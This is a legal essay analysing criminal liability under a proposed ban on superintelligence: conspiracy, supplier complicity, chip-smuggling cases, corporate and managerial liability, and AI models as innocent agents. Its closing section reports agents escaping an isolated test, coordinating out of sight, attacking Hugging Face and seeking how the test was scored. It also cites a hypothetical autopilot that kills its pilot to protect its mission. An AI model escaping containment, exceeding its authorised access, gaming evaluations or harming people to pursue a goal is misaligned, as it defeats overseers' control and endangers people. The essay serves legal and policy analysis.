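Justice Wiley Rutledge dissented in Pinkerton, arguing that guilt for serious crimes should be "personal, not vicarious". Many lawyers still agree with him. In his *Petition* (2025), Deon Reese, convicted over a robbery in which an intruder shot a drug dealer, asked the Supreme Court to overrule Pinkerton. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2025) supported him. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025) defended the rule as ordinary agency law, under which each business partner's acts bind the others, and noted that the Court had declined similar requests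 in 2022 and 2024.

The department also argued that Congress knows about the Pinkerton rule when it writes new crimes. On that view, the rule would apply to a federal ban on superintelligence unless Congress excluded it. The Model Penal Code doesn't adopt the Pinkerton rule, so a state that follows the code closely would have to prove that each defendant was an accomplice.

### Projects that fail and people who leave

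Conspirators remain guilty even if their aim turns out to be impossible, as the English Act expressly provides. In *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003), police had already seized a truckload of drugs when two men came to collect the truck. The US Supreme Court held that a conspiracy does not automatically end when the government defeats its purpose. If officials secretly disabled the joint project's chips, an engineer who then joined the plan could still be guilty of conspiracy.

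According to the Congressional Research Service, a court can also punish a conspiracy that started before a statute made its aim illegal, provided that it continued afterwards and the jury doesn't convict on the earlier conduct alone. Having signed their contract a year before the ban therefore wouldn't protect the four parties if they carried on after it took effect.

Withdrawing from a conspiracy takes more than losing interest. In *Pinkerton*, the Court required "affirmative action" to withdraw, and in *Smith v. United States* (2013) it put the burden of proving withdrawal on the defendant. Under the Model Penal Code, a person abandoning the agreement must tell the other conspirators or inform the authorities. An engineer who resigns with a note citing only family reasons probably hasn't withdrawn, but she probably has if the note says she will not help build a superintelligence.

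Withdrawing from a conspiracy protects a member from liability for the others' later crimes and starts the time limit for prosecuting her. She can still be liable for the original conspiracy. The Model Penal Code's renunciation defence requires her to have "thwarted the success of the conspiracy", whereas someone who has only attempted a crime may just need to give up. A director might be able to cancel the project, but an engineer's best hope is to report it early enough for officials to stop it. A legislature that wants insiders to come forward should protect them even if officials fail to stop the project.

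### The case against conspiracy law

In a 1912 Supreme Court dissent, Holmes warned that conspiracy left a very wide opening for oppression. Francis Sayre, a law professor, called it a "veritable quicksand" in 1922. Senior federal judges complained in 1925 that prosecutors were using conspiracy charges to turn joint misdemeanours into felonies and to bring in improper evidence. The textbook chapter *Conspiracy* describes critics' fear that courts will punish people for what they say or for associating with the guilty. It also describes how governments have used conspiracy laws against strikes and political dissent.

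The Supreme Court's usual reason for punishing conspiracy, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, is that groups are more dangerous than individuals. Groups are more likely to succeed, their members are less likely to back out, and they can commit crimes that one person could not. They may also go on to commit other crimes.

The point about complexity is unusually strong for AI, because nobody could carry out stage 3 alone. The claim that members rarely back out is less convincing. A gang of three can control its members, but a laboratory employs hundreds of people who can object, resign or talk to a journalist. Money may still keep them there, particularly if they would lose valuable shares by leaving.

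A junior engineer who maintains the data-loading code for stage 3 is a good test of the criticism. Knowing what the directors want doesn't make her a conspirator under the code. The Hawaii commentary gives the example of a malt dealer who sells to an illegal distillery. If the distiller could easily buy malt elsewhere, the sale is weak evidence that the dealer wanted to help. Similarly, if the laboratory could replace the engineer within a week, her work is weak evidence that she wants to help the directors achieve their goal.

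Many people join AI laboratories because they believe in the mission. An employee who told her interviewer that she wanted to help build a superintelligence, and then knowingly worked on a plan to do it, could be guilty of the same conspiracy as the directors. The court might admit their emails as evidence against her and try her alongside them. Under Pinkerton, she could also be liable for the completed crime. The argument that groups are dangerous justifies stopping the project, but it is a poor reason to treat her as the directors' equal, since the project would have gone ahead without her.

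Congress could reduce the problem by limiting the ban to people with authority over a project. The court in Pinkerton recognised an exception for participants whom a crime's definition does not punish, so a court might infer that Congress meant to spare junior staff from conspiracy charges as well, but an explicit exemption in the statute would be safer.

Laboratories that share safety research have a stronger defence. Suppose two rivals, each planning its own superintelligence, agree to exchange methods for detecting when a model deceives its testers. Each knows what the other is building, and better tests may help both to continue. But they agreed to make models safer, and they could carry out that agreement in full without either of them building anything illegal. Two thieves do not become partners by selling to the same fence, and the exchange likewise does not turn two separate projects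 into one conspiracy.

The defence would weaken if the laboratories had agreed to share the research so that both could complete stage 5, or if the "safety" methods mainly served to train more capable models. Prosecutors would then have evidence that the laboratories' purpose was to help each other commit the crime. Since laboratories can't always tell in advance which methods will also improve performance, some might stop sharing altogether. A ban could avoid this by expressly protecting the exchange of test results and safety methods, at least when the laboratories also give them to the regulator.

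## Liability of chip suppliers, cloud providers, investors and recruiters

Like the cloud company in the joint contract, most outsiders in stage 2 may know the directors' aim without sharing it. American judges faced the same problem in earlier cases about people who sold goods and services to criminals.

### Sugar, morphine and an answering service

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the US Supreme Court held that five dealers near Utica, New York, had not joined a distillers' conspiracy by selling sugar, yeast and tin cans that ended up at illegal stills in the 1930s. At most, the dealers knew that customers would use the goods to make illegal spirits. One of them, a grocer called Alberico, had refused to give a distiller credit because "your business is too risky". The government had not shown that the dealers knew the distillers were working together, and the Court did not decide whether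 that knowledge would have made them guilty.

Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the US Supreme Court upheld a supplier's conviction. Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler, sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. In late 1939 the company was sending Tate at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, 300 times as much morphine. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned Direct Sales that convicted doctors were using it as a source, but the company kept offering bulk discounts and sent Tate a red sticker encouraging him to order ahead.

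The Court reasoned that anyone might buy sugar, whereas morphine sold outside the restricted trade normally goes to addicts. A seller can therefore infer much more about a buyer from a huge order for morphine than from a huge order for sugar. Direct Sales had also promoted the sales, and it had a "stake in the venture" because it knew that these profits could come only from Tate's illegal trade. The Court added that a seller who knows about a buyer's plans but does not encourage him may escape a conspiracy charge, even after a long series of sales.

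Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in California and admitted that nine or ten of his customers were prostitutes. In *People v. Lauria*, decided in 1967, the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the conspiracy charge against him. It listed facts that can show that a supplier who knows about a crime also intends to help it:

- he charges inflated prices or has some other special interest in the crime
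- his goods have no lawful use
- he sells far more than lawful demand could explain, or sells mostly to criminals

None of these applied to Lauria. The court thought knowledge alone might be enough for a very serious crime, and gave the example of selling petrol to someone making Molotov cocktails for terrorism. It refused to extend this to minor offences, and left the question open for felonies that are "merely prohibited wrongs".

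Prosecutors would compare superintelligence to petrol bombs. If a legislature banned it because it might kill everyone, a judge could hardly treat building one as a technical offence. Breaking a compute limit looks more like distilling spirits without paying the tax, the crime in United States v. Falcone, because a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP may produce something harmless, such as a good translator.

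Within the United States, AI chips are currently more like sugar than morphine, because buyers need no licence and the size of an order does not by itself make it suspicious. An order for 100,000 H100s, which would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price, would be extraordinary for a university but not for a company with a popular chatbot. If the law required a licence for every large cluster, as the MIRI draft agreement's monitoring rules might lead governments to do, a seller who supplied an unlicensed buyer would find it much harder to claim that he suspected nothing.

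### The fault required for aiding a crime

Under section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code, a supplier who has not agreed to anything can still be an accomplice, but only if he helps with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. The American Law Institute considered a wider rule for people who knowingly give substantial help, but rejected it.

The section has a separate rule for crimes that require a result. An accomplice must want to help with the conduct, but needs only the level of fault about the result that the crime itself requires. If a ban punished people who recklessly create a superintelligence, a supplier who wanted the final run to go ahead and consciously ignored the risk could be an accomplice once a superintelligence existed. Prosecutors would argue that a cloud company paid by the hour wants the run to go ahead. The company would answer that it wants only the money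 and would just as willingly host other work, such as a weather model.

The leading federal case on accomplice liability is *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), about a drug deal at which someone fired a gun. The Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend to help the whole crime, including the use of the gun. A person who actively takes part has that intent if he learns about the gun early enough to walk away. The Court expressly left open the case of a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the criminal will use it. Most chip makers and cloud companies would be in the same position, so *Rosemond* does not settle whether they would be guilty.

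Three recent civil cases in the US Supreme Court favour suppliers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by hosting Islamic State content, because they had given the group no special treatment. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), it accepted that gun makers knew some dealers were selling illegally to traffickers, but rejected Mexico's claim because Mexico had not identified particular sales that the makers had tried to help. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), an internet provider had received 163,148 notices of copyright infringement in about two years. Sony said that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, and a jury awarded $1 billion. The Court held that Cox was not liable because it had neither encouraged infringement nor designed its service for it.

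*Cox* is the least useful guide to a criminal ban. The majority was reluctant to extend liability partly because the Copyright Act has no provision on helpers, whereas Congress has passed a general statute on aiding federal crimes. The suppliers in all three cases also had many customers and little idea which of them would break the law, but a company filling a $3 billion order knows who the buyer is and may have read the buyer's plans.

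In a separate opinion in *Cox*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that courts can sometimes infer intent from certainty. If someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, a court may treat the supplier as intending to help, even if he would prefer that nobody got hurt. But she was discussing civil liability, and a chip seller is rarely that certain. He may know that the laboratory wants a superintelligence but doubt that it can build one.

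### Helping with a crime that never happens

In stage 2 the laboratory probably hasn't committed a criminal attempt yet, so prosecutors who want to charge a supplier at that point need an offence other than complicity.

| Offence | What the helper must want or believe | Must the main crime happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal aiding and abetting | Intends to help the offence succeed | Yes, but the main crime can itself be an attempt |
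| Aiding under the Model Penal Code | Wants to promote or help the crime | No; if it isn't even attempted, the helper can be guilty of an attempt |
| Criminal facilitation in New York | Believes he is probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime | Yes, and it must be a felony |
| Section 44 of England's Serious Crime Act 2007 | Intends to encourage or assist an offence | No |
| Section 45 | Believes that an offence will happen and that his act will help | No |
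| Section 46 | Believes that at least one of several offences will happen and that his act will help | No |
| Solicitation under section 5.02 of the Model Penal Code | Wants the crime to happen and asks or encourages someone to take part | No, and the other person can refuse |

Section 5.01(3) of the Model Penal Code treats conduct designed to help another person commit a crime as an attempt, even if the other person never attempts it. Read literally, the section could make an investor who pays for the chips because he wants a superintelligence guilty of an attempt in stage 2, even though the directors who take his money are still only preparing.

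New York's facilitation offence covers people who help without sharing the criminal's purpose, which would make it useful against suppliers. But the help must "in fact" aid someone to commit a felony, so the offence doesn't cover a sale in stage 2 unless the laboratory later commits a felony. An attempted felony might be enough, because attempting most felonies is itself a felony in New York. The offence also covers only felonies under New York law, so it couldn't be used to enforce a purely federal ban.

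The English offences are the broadest. A seller can be guilty under section 45 as soon as he delivers the chips, even if the laboratory goes bankrupt the next day. He must believe that the laboratory will carry out the forbidden conduct and that the chips will help, but under section 47 he need only be reckless about the result. A sales director who believed that the final run would go ahead, and saw a one-in-ten chance that it would produce a superintelligence, might be guilty. Someone who took the same risk by starting the run himself would not be guilty of attempt in England, because attempt requires intent.

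That is hard to justify unless suppliers are more dangerous than the people they supply, which they usually aren't. Section 50 reduces the problem by giving a defence to people who acted reasonably, and it requires courts to consider the seriousness of the expected crime and the defendant's claimed purpose. A supplier who told the regulator about the order would have a much better defence than one who told nobody, but even he couldn't be sure of an acquittal when he signed the contract.

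### Chip-smuggling prosecutions

The judges in Lauria's case pointed out that the state could license answering services, or make it a crime to supply one to prostitutes. The United States already controls exports of advanced AI chips in a similar way. Exporting them to China without the required licence can be a crime, whatever the buyer plans to do with them.

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from the Houston area, and his company pleaded guilty in 2025 over a scheme to send Nvidia chips worth $160 million to China and Hong Kong. They had labeled the goods on shipping papers as items such as adapter modules. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. Prosecutors called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case and did not speculate about what was being done with the chips, according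 to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). If they had charged Hsu with helping a Chinese laboratory build a prohibited model, they would have had to find the laboratory and prove what it was building.

In October 2026, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that prosecutors had charged him and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. They accused Sun of helping to stage dummy servers for a government inspection after the real ones were gone. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that he and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move the labels and serial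 numbers. The export-control count carries up to 20 years in prison. The other two defendants, one of them a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, have not pleaded guilty, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

Sentences can be much shorter than the maximum. In June 2026, a federal judge in California sentenced another defendant to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

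These cases are good evidence that prosecutors can punish supply without proving what the buyer was going to do, but weaker evidence that such a law would stop a project. Prosecutors say that Sun's group diverted servers worth at least $510 million in a few weeks of 2025, long before anyone was arrested. Fake labels also make it easier to prove that a defendant knew he was breaking the law, which export-control crimes require, so an honest company that misjudged a licensing rule would be harder to convict. Current export law would not stop the example laboratory from filling an American data centre with American chips, so a domestic ban would need its own supply offence.

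### Four people in stage 2

Suppose a ban makes it a serious crime to create a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly but does not mention suppliers or precursor runs. Four people have read a prospectus in which a laboratory describes its aim as superintelligence.

The chip maker's sales director sells 100,000 standard chips at the usual price. She is probably not guilty under American law, because the chips have many lawful uses and her company earns nothing extra if the laboratory succeeds. Her position would be worse if the company had taken part of the payment in shares, or had split the delivery between several shell companies to hide its size. In England, she could be guilty under section 45 if she believed that the laboratory would use the chips in work leading to the final run and saw a real risk that a superintelligence would result. She might argue that the chips will be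 obsolete by the final run, which is years away, but even if true, this is a poor answer if the laboratory needs them to build the model that will design the successor.

The cloud provider's manager has a similar defence while he only rents out servers. But his company will be involved for years, and he may learn more in that time. If the laboratory tells him in stage 5 that the run now on his servers should produce a superintelligence, he knows the customer and the particular crime, and he can end his part in it by cutting off access. If he keeps the run going, a jury could more easily infer that he wants it to succeed, especially if his engineers have redesigned the network for it. He should insist in stage 2 on a contract that lets him cut off access.

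Unlike a chip maker, a passive investor has a stake in the venture, because his shares become more valuable if the laboratory succeeds. That doesn't prove that he wants a superintelligence, and a pension fund with a 0.1% holding may have no view at all. If he bought new shares from the laboratory, his money could pay for chips, but if he bought existing shares from a former employee, the laboratory received nothing and he has hardly helped it. The investor most at risk is one who buys new shares and writes to the directors that he is paying for a superintelligence. He could be guilty of an attempt under section 5.01(3), or of an offence under section 44 in England, before the laboratory spends any of the money.

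A recruiter who urges a researcher to join a team that will train a superintelligence, and who wants the project to succeed, could be guilty of solicitation under the Model Penal Code as soon as he asks, even if she refuses. He must encourage specific conduct that would be a crime, an attempt or complicity, so offering her a job as a "research engineer" would probably be too vague. A recruiter who cares only about his fee lacks the necessary purpose, though he might still be liable in England under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007. If he falsely tells her that the team is building a medical model, she may be an innocent agent, and his deception would be evidence that he knew what the work was for.

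The general federal solicitation statute covers only violent felonies, and training a neural network does not involve physical force. Congress would have to add solicitation to the ban before federal prosecutors could charge the recruiter with it. If the researcher accepted the offer and both of them wanted a superintelligence, prosecutors could charge conspiracy instead.

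## Companies, managers and AI systems that do the work: who counts as the offender

Work inside the laboratory may be so divided that nobody commits the whole crime alone. One team prepares the data, another operates the chips, a third tests the model, and the directors approve the budget. By stage 5, the model may be doing most of the work. Prosecutors must then decide whether to charge the company, the people who run it, or both, and how to treat the work done by the model.

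### How an American company commits a crime

In the early 1900s, managers at the New York Central railroad committed a federal crime by secretly refunding part of the published freight rate to companies that shipped sugar. The railroad argued that a conviction would punish its innocent shareholders. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld a fine of $108,000. It reasoned that a company profits from what its agents do within their authority, and that many such offences would go unpunished if only individuals could be guilty.

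Federal courts now apply this rule, known as vicarious liability, to crimes in general. A company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, even if the employee is junior or disobeying orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. His managers had told him not to take part in any such boycott, but the Ninth Circuit upheld Hilton's conviction under antitrust law.

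Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but didn't report these. The trial judge told jurors to add up what different employees knew, so that if one knew one part of the reporting rules and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, approved the instruction, worried that companies could otherwise avoid liability by dividing information among their staff.

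Suppose a ban covers models that can automate AI research. A tester at the example laboratory finds that the stage 3 model can do this and files a report. An engineer who has never seen the report then starts using the model inside the company. The tester didn't use the model and the engineer didn't know what it could do, so possibly neither is guilty. But if a court combines the employees' knowledge, the company knew what the model could do and used it anyway.

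### Whether a company can have a purpose

An attempt requires purpose, and courts are much less willing to combine several people's intentions than to combine their knowledge. A federal trial court in Pennsylvania held in *United States v. LBS Bank-New York* (1990) that employees' knowledge can be combined but their specific intent cannot. Even in the Bank of New England's case, the jury had to find that the bank broke the law wilfully, either because an employee did so or because the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., went further in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, and refused to let the government prove a guilty state of mind by combining innocent employees' knowledge.

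This caution makes sense because combining what employees know doesn't create an aim that none of them has. If one engineer knows the size of a training run, another knows how capable the last model was and a third knows the plan for stage 5, together they may have enough information to predict a superintelligence, even if none of them wants one.

An American company can be guilty of an attempt if one person has the necessary purpose, and that person doesn't have to be a director. Suppose the directors want only a better coding assistant, but the engineer who sets up the final run hopes it will produce a superintelligence and thinks this would make the company rich. He is doing his job and means to benefit the company, so if the rule is applied strictly, both he and the company have attempted the crime. Prosecutors might decline to charge the company, since under Justice Department guidelines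 they should consider how widespread the wrongdoing was and whether management took part.

The Model Penal Code makes it harder to convict companies. For most serious crimes, section 2.07 makes a company liable only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence. But the wider rule applies to offences outside the code if the legislature plainly meant companies to be liable, as it surely would with a ban on superintelligence.

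Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, by contrast, prosecutors can prove a company's intention by showing that its corporate culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. A laboratory that recruits staff, raises money and awards bonuses on the promise of superintelligence would find it hard to deny intending to build it, even if no email recorded a decision to do so. The rule fits how people ordinarily talk about organisations, since they say that a company is trying to enter a market without having one employee in mind. But it could also lead to a company being convicted over a slogan that its managers had stopped believing years earlier.

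### The English rule and its reform

To decide whether a company was at fault, English law traditionally looked to its "directing mind and will". In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer full price after the manager failed to notice that the cheaper packets had run out. Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the company had taken proper care. The House of Lords accepted that the manager was another person, because only people near the top, such as directors, counted as the company itself.

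As a result, large companies were harder to convict than small ones. In a one-person firm the owner is the directing mind, but in a multinational several layers of management may separate the board from the crime. In 2018, English judges dismissed fraud charges against Barclays over a deal to raise money from Qatar, even though prosecutors alleged that very senior executives were involved. The board had kept the final decision, so those executives were not the directing mind for that deal. Under this rule, the head of research at an AI company could run stages 3 to 5 for years without making the company guilty.

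Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 introduced a broader test for offences such as fraud, bribery and money laundering. A company is guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run all or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in running them. A head of research fits this definition well, but the test does not cover building a superintelligence because that is not an economic crime.

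The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included a clause extending the senior-manager rule to all offences. Under that rule, the head of research's purpose would be enough to convict the company of attempting to build a superintelligence. The engineer who privately hoped to build one would not be senior enough, so English law would still be narrower than American federal law. Parliament could instead put a separate test for corporate liability in the ban.

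Germany doesn't convict companies of crimes, but regulators and courts can fine them for what their managers do. In France, a company is liable for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf.

### Managers who failed to prevent the crime

Joseph Dotterweich was the general manager of a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some of the drugs it shipped were adulterated or mislabelled. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he knew about the shipments, because he stood "in responsible relation to a public danger".

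In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied this doctrine to John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in an Acme warehouse in Baltimore and written to him about it. He asked his staff and learned that a local vice-president was dealing with the problem, but a second inspection found rodents again. Park was fined $250 because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had not done so. The Court recognised a defence for an officer who was "powerless" to prevent a violation.

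Responsible officers can also be sent to prison. In 2010, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran a company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that may have made tens of thousands of people ill. They pleaded guilty as responsible officers but denied knowing that the eggs were contaminated. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld their three-month prison sentences by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the law punished the men for their own failure to act, not for their employees' crimes. One judge in the majority thought the sentences acceptable because the DeCosters had been negligent. The dissenting judge objected to imprisoning people without proof of a guilty mind.

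Judges would be reluctant to apply Park's standard to a superintelligence offence carrying 20 years in prison unless Congress had expressly told them to. The drug and food cases involved minor offences with a maximum of one year. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), about an unregistered machine gun, the Supreme Court said that a severe penalty is a reason to think Congress meant to require a guilty mind. Park's standard would otherwise suit a ban on superintelligence, because the ban would protect the public from a danger far worse than contaminated food, and AI executives know much more about their largest training runs than Park knew about one warehouse.

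The Sanders-Casar bill appears to combine both approaches. It aims its 20-year maximum at decision-makers but, according to Tom's Guide, requires recklessness. A chief executive who had no idea a precursor run was taking place could be guilty under *Park* but not under a recklessness standard. The junior engineer who maintains data-loading code might escape the severest penalty even if she knew exactly what the run was for, because she is not a decision-maker.

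Reason refers to "policymakers at federally chartered AI companies" when it describes the people facing criminal penalties. If the bill limits corporate offenders in that way, a laboratory that never applied for a charter might argue that its managers are not covered. Prosecutors would have to treat them as unaffiliated individuals, even though they work for a company. It would be safer to cover anyone with authority over a training run, whether or not their company has a charter.

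A good compromise would be to make it a minor offence for managers to fail to take reasonable care to prevent a prohibited run, and a serious offence to knowingly or recklessly allow one. The minor offence would cover executives who arranged not to receive test results. If the prohibited act was the precursor run, it would cover them before stage 6.

### Dissolving the company

A court can't imprison a company, and a laboratory worth hundreds of billions of dollars might regard a fine as a cost of doing business. The sponsors' answer is the corporate death penalty, which according to MeriTalk would dissolve a company and cancel its charter. French judges can already dissolve a company that was set up to commit a crime, or that its owners diverted from its proper business to commit a serious one. The example laboratory might count as a company set up to commit a crime, but a search company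 that carried out one illegal training run would not.

The best-known example of a company that collapsed after a prosecution is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. In June 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by persuading employees to destroy documents as regulators began to investigate. Andersen, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, stopped auditing public companies that August, and its clients and most of its staff left that year. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if the firm "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful".

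The jurors had also asked whether they all had to agree on which employee had corruptly persuaded others, and the judge said no. Under vicarious liability, the conduct of a few people was enough to convict a firm in which most employees had never worked on Enron.

Andersen's collapse shows that a conviction, or even an indictment, can do irreversible damage before an appeal court corrects a mistake. It is weaker evidence about formal dissolution, because no judge ordered the firm to close. Auditors depend more than most companies on their reputation, and one with a criminal conviction generally can't audit listed companies. Gabriel Markoff, in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), looked at publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. A company whose chatbot has customers might also survive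 a conviction, which is one reason the bill's sponsors want a court to be able to close it.

Dissolving the laboratory would not necessarily stop the project. A dissolved company's creditors usually want its assets sold, and the laboratory's most valuable assets would be its chips, research and model weights. Its researchers could join a competitor within weeks, as many of Andersen's accountants did. Forfeiture would deal with part of this problem, because according to Tom's Guide it could extend to intellectual property connected with a violation.

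Courts should secure the weights and chips immediately but wait to dissolve the company until the appeals are over. Stopping the training run for three years does much less harm than dissolution to a company that turns out to be innocent, and it protects the public just as well in the meantime.

### When the model does the work

Developers already delegate a substantial amount of AI research to models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern" able to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI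 added that people still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security, over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

These figures come from the companies themselves, and neither describes a model that builds its successor alone. But they make stage 5 easier to imagine and raise a problem for the rules on company liability. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's crime, but a model is not an employee. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so a program can't be anyone's agent in the legal sense. If a model's work shows that its successor will be superintelligent, but the model records the result in a log that nobody reads, it is doubtful whether the company knows it.

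The Singapore Court of Appeal considered a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a civil case about trading software that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The majority decided what the trader knew by looking at the programmer's state of mind. That works for software that always follows the rules its programmer chose, but less well for a neural network, whose developers may not know what it will do.

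Criminal law doesn't treat a model as an offender, because it is not a legal person. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, too, only people and organisations could face punishment. The bill would treat a prohibited system much as the law treats an illegal weapon. Its new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the sponsors' press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

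### Innocent agents

Courts have long convicted people who commit crimes through innocent agents. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother tried to kill her baby by giving the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, and telling her it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and the nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though she hadn't planned for the boy to give the poison.

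Federal law has a broad version of this rule. Under 18 U.S.C. section 2(b), anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would be a federal offence had he or another person performed it directly. Prosecutors can therefore combine one party's conduct with another's guilty mind. The Supreme Court reached a similar result before Congress enacted this wording, in *United States v. Giles* (1937). A bank teller hid deposit slips, so the bookkeepers unknowingly made false entries. The Court held that the teller had made those entries just as if he had written them himself.

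Section 2(b) refers to causing an act and doesn't say that a person must perform it, so it is easier to apply to an AI model than the Model Penal Code's rule, which refers to an "innocent or irresponsible person". But prosecutors may not need either rule. Someone who kills with a time bomb is guilty of murder without any rule about innocent agents. In the same way, if a model is a tool, a developer who uses it to build a prohibited system is the person who built it.

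Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, explored these possibilities in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). He proposed three models of liability:

- The AI system is an innocent agent, and the programmer or user who exploits it is the offender.
- The system commits an offence that nobody planned, but a programmer or user is liable because it was a natural and probable consequence of what they did.
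- The system itself is liable, if it meets the legal requirements for conduct and fault.

Hallevy illustrated the second model with an autopilot programmed to protect its mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, the system treats him as a threat and kills him. For the third model, he argued that a machine can satisfy legal definitions of knowledge and intent by receiving information and pursuing a goal, and that courts could adapt punishments to machines, for example by deleting the software in place of the death penalty.

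In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016), Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend rejected the third model because they argued that blame requires the ability to reflect on one's conduct and understand why it was wrong, which robots lacked. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch thought punishing an AI system could be coherent in principle, but concluded that modest changes to criminal and civil law would deal with most cases with fewer drawbacks.

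For a ban on superintelligence, the critics of convicting AI systems have the better argument. Deleting a dangerous system may be essential, but a regulator can do that without a trial. Convicting the system could even help its developers, who would tell the jury that it was the real offender. Hallevy's second model of liability is more useful, but a rule that convicted developers of a serious crime because it was a probable consequence of their actions would ignore the difference between someone who wants a result and someone who should have expected it.

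### Developers who intend, foresee or are surprised

The table covers an employee who sets the model to work in stage 5. Creating a superintelligence is assumed to be a crime, with no separate offence for precursor systems.

| What the developer thinks at the start | Attempt, while the successor is unfinished | Completed crime, if the law requires purpose or knowledge | Completed crime, if recklessness is enough |
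|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a superintelligence | Likely | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't want one but is practically certain | Likely under the Model Penal Code, once he has nothing left to do; possible in England | Yes | Yes |
| Sees a one-in-ten chance | No | No | Yes, if the risk was unjustifiable |
| Never considers the possibility | No | No | No |

The outcome of the second case is uncertain in England because jurors may, but don't have to, find that someone intended a result he knew was virtually certain. The House of Lords confirmed this in *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case.

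A developer who wants a superintelligence might still argue that the model's own decisions broke the link between his conduct and the result. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for a user who injected himself and died, because the user was an adult who had made a free and informed choice. If a court regards the model as a tool, there is no such person whose choice could break the link. Even if the model chose a training method nobody had thought of, its developer would be in much the same position as the mother in Michael's case, because he got the result he wanted by an unexpected route. The Model Penal Code's exclusion of results that are "too remote or accidental" would not cover a successor that the developer asked for.

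OpenAI's agents have already surprised their developer. MeriTalk reports that they escaped from an isolated test environment before breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that they also accessed four other public services. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored, though METR had to infer this from records of their behaviour and reasoning.

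OpenAI had asked the agents to hack as part of a cybersecurity test, but not to attack Hugging Face. If nobody at the company wanted the break-in, nobody wilfully caused it under section 2(b), and a prosecutor could not rely on innocent agency. The same would apply to a developer who gave a stage 4 model an ordinary research task and found that it had started training a successor.

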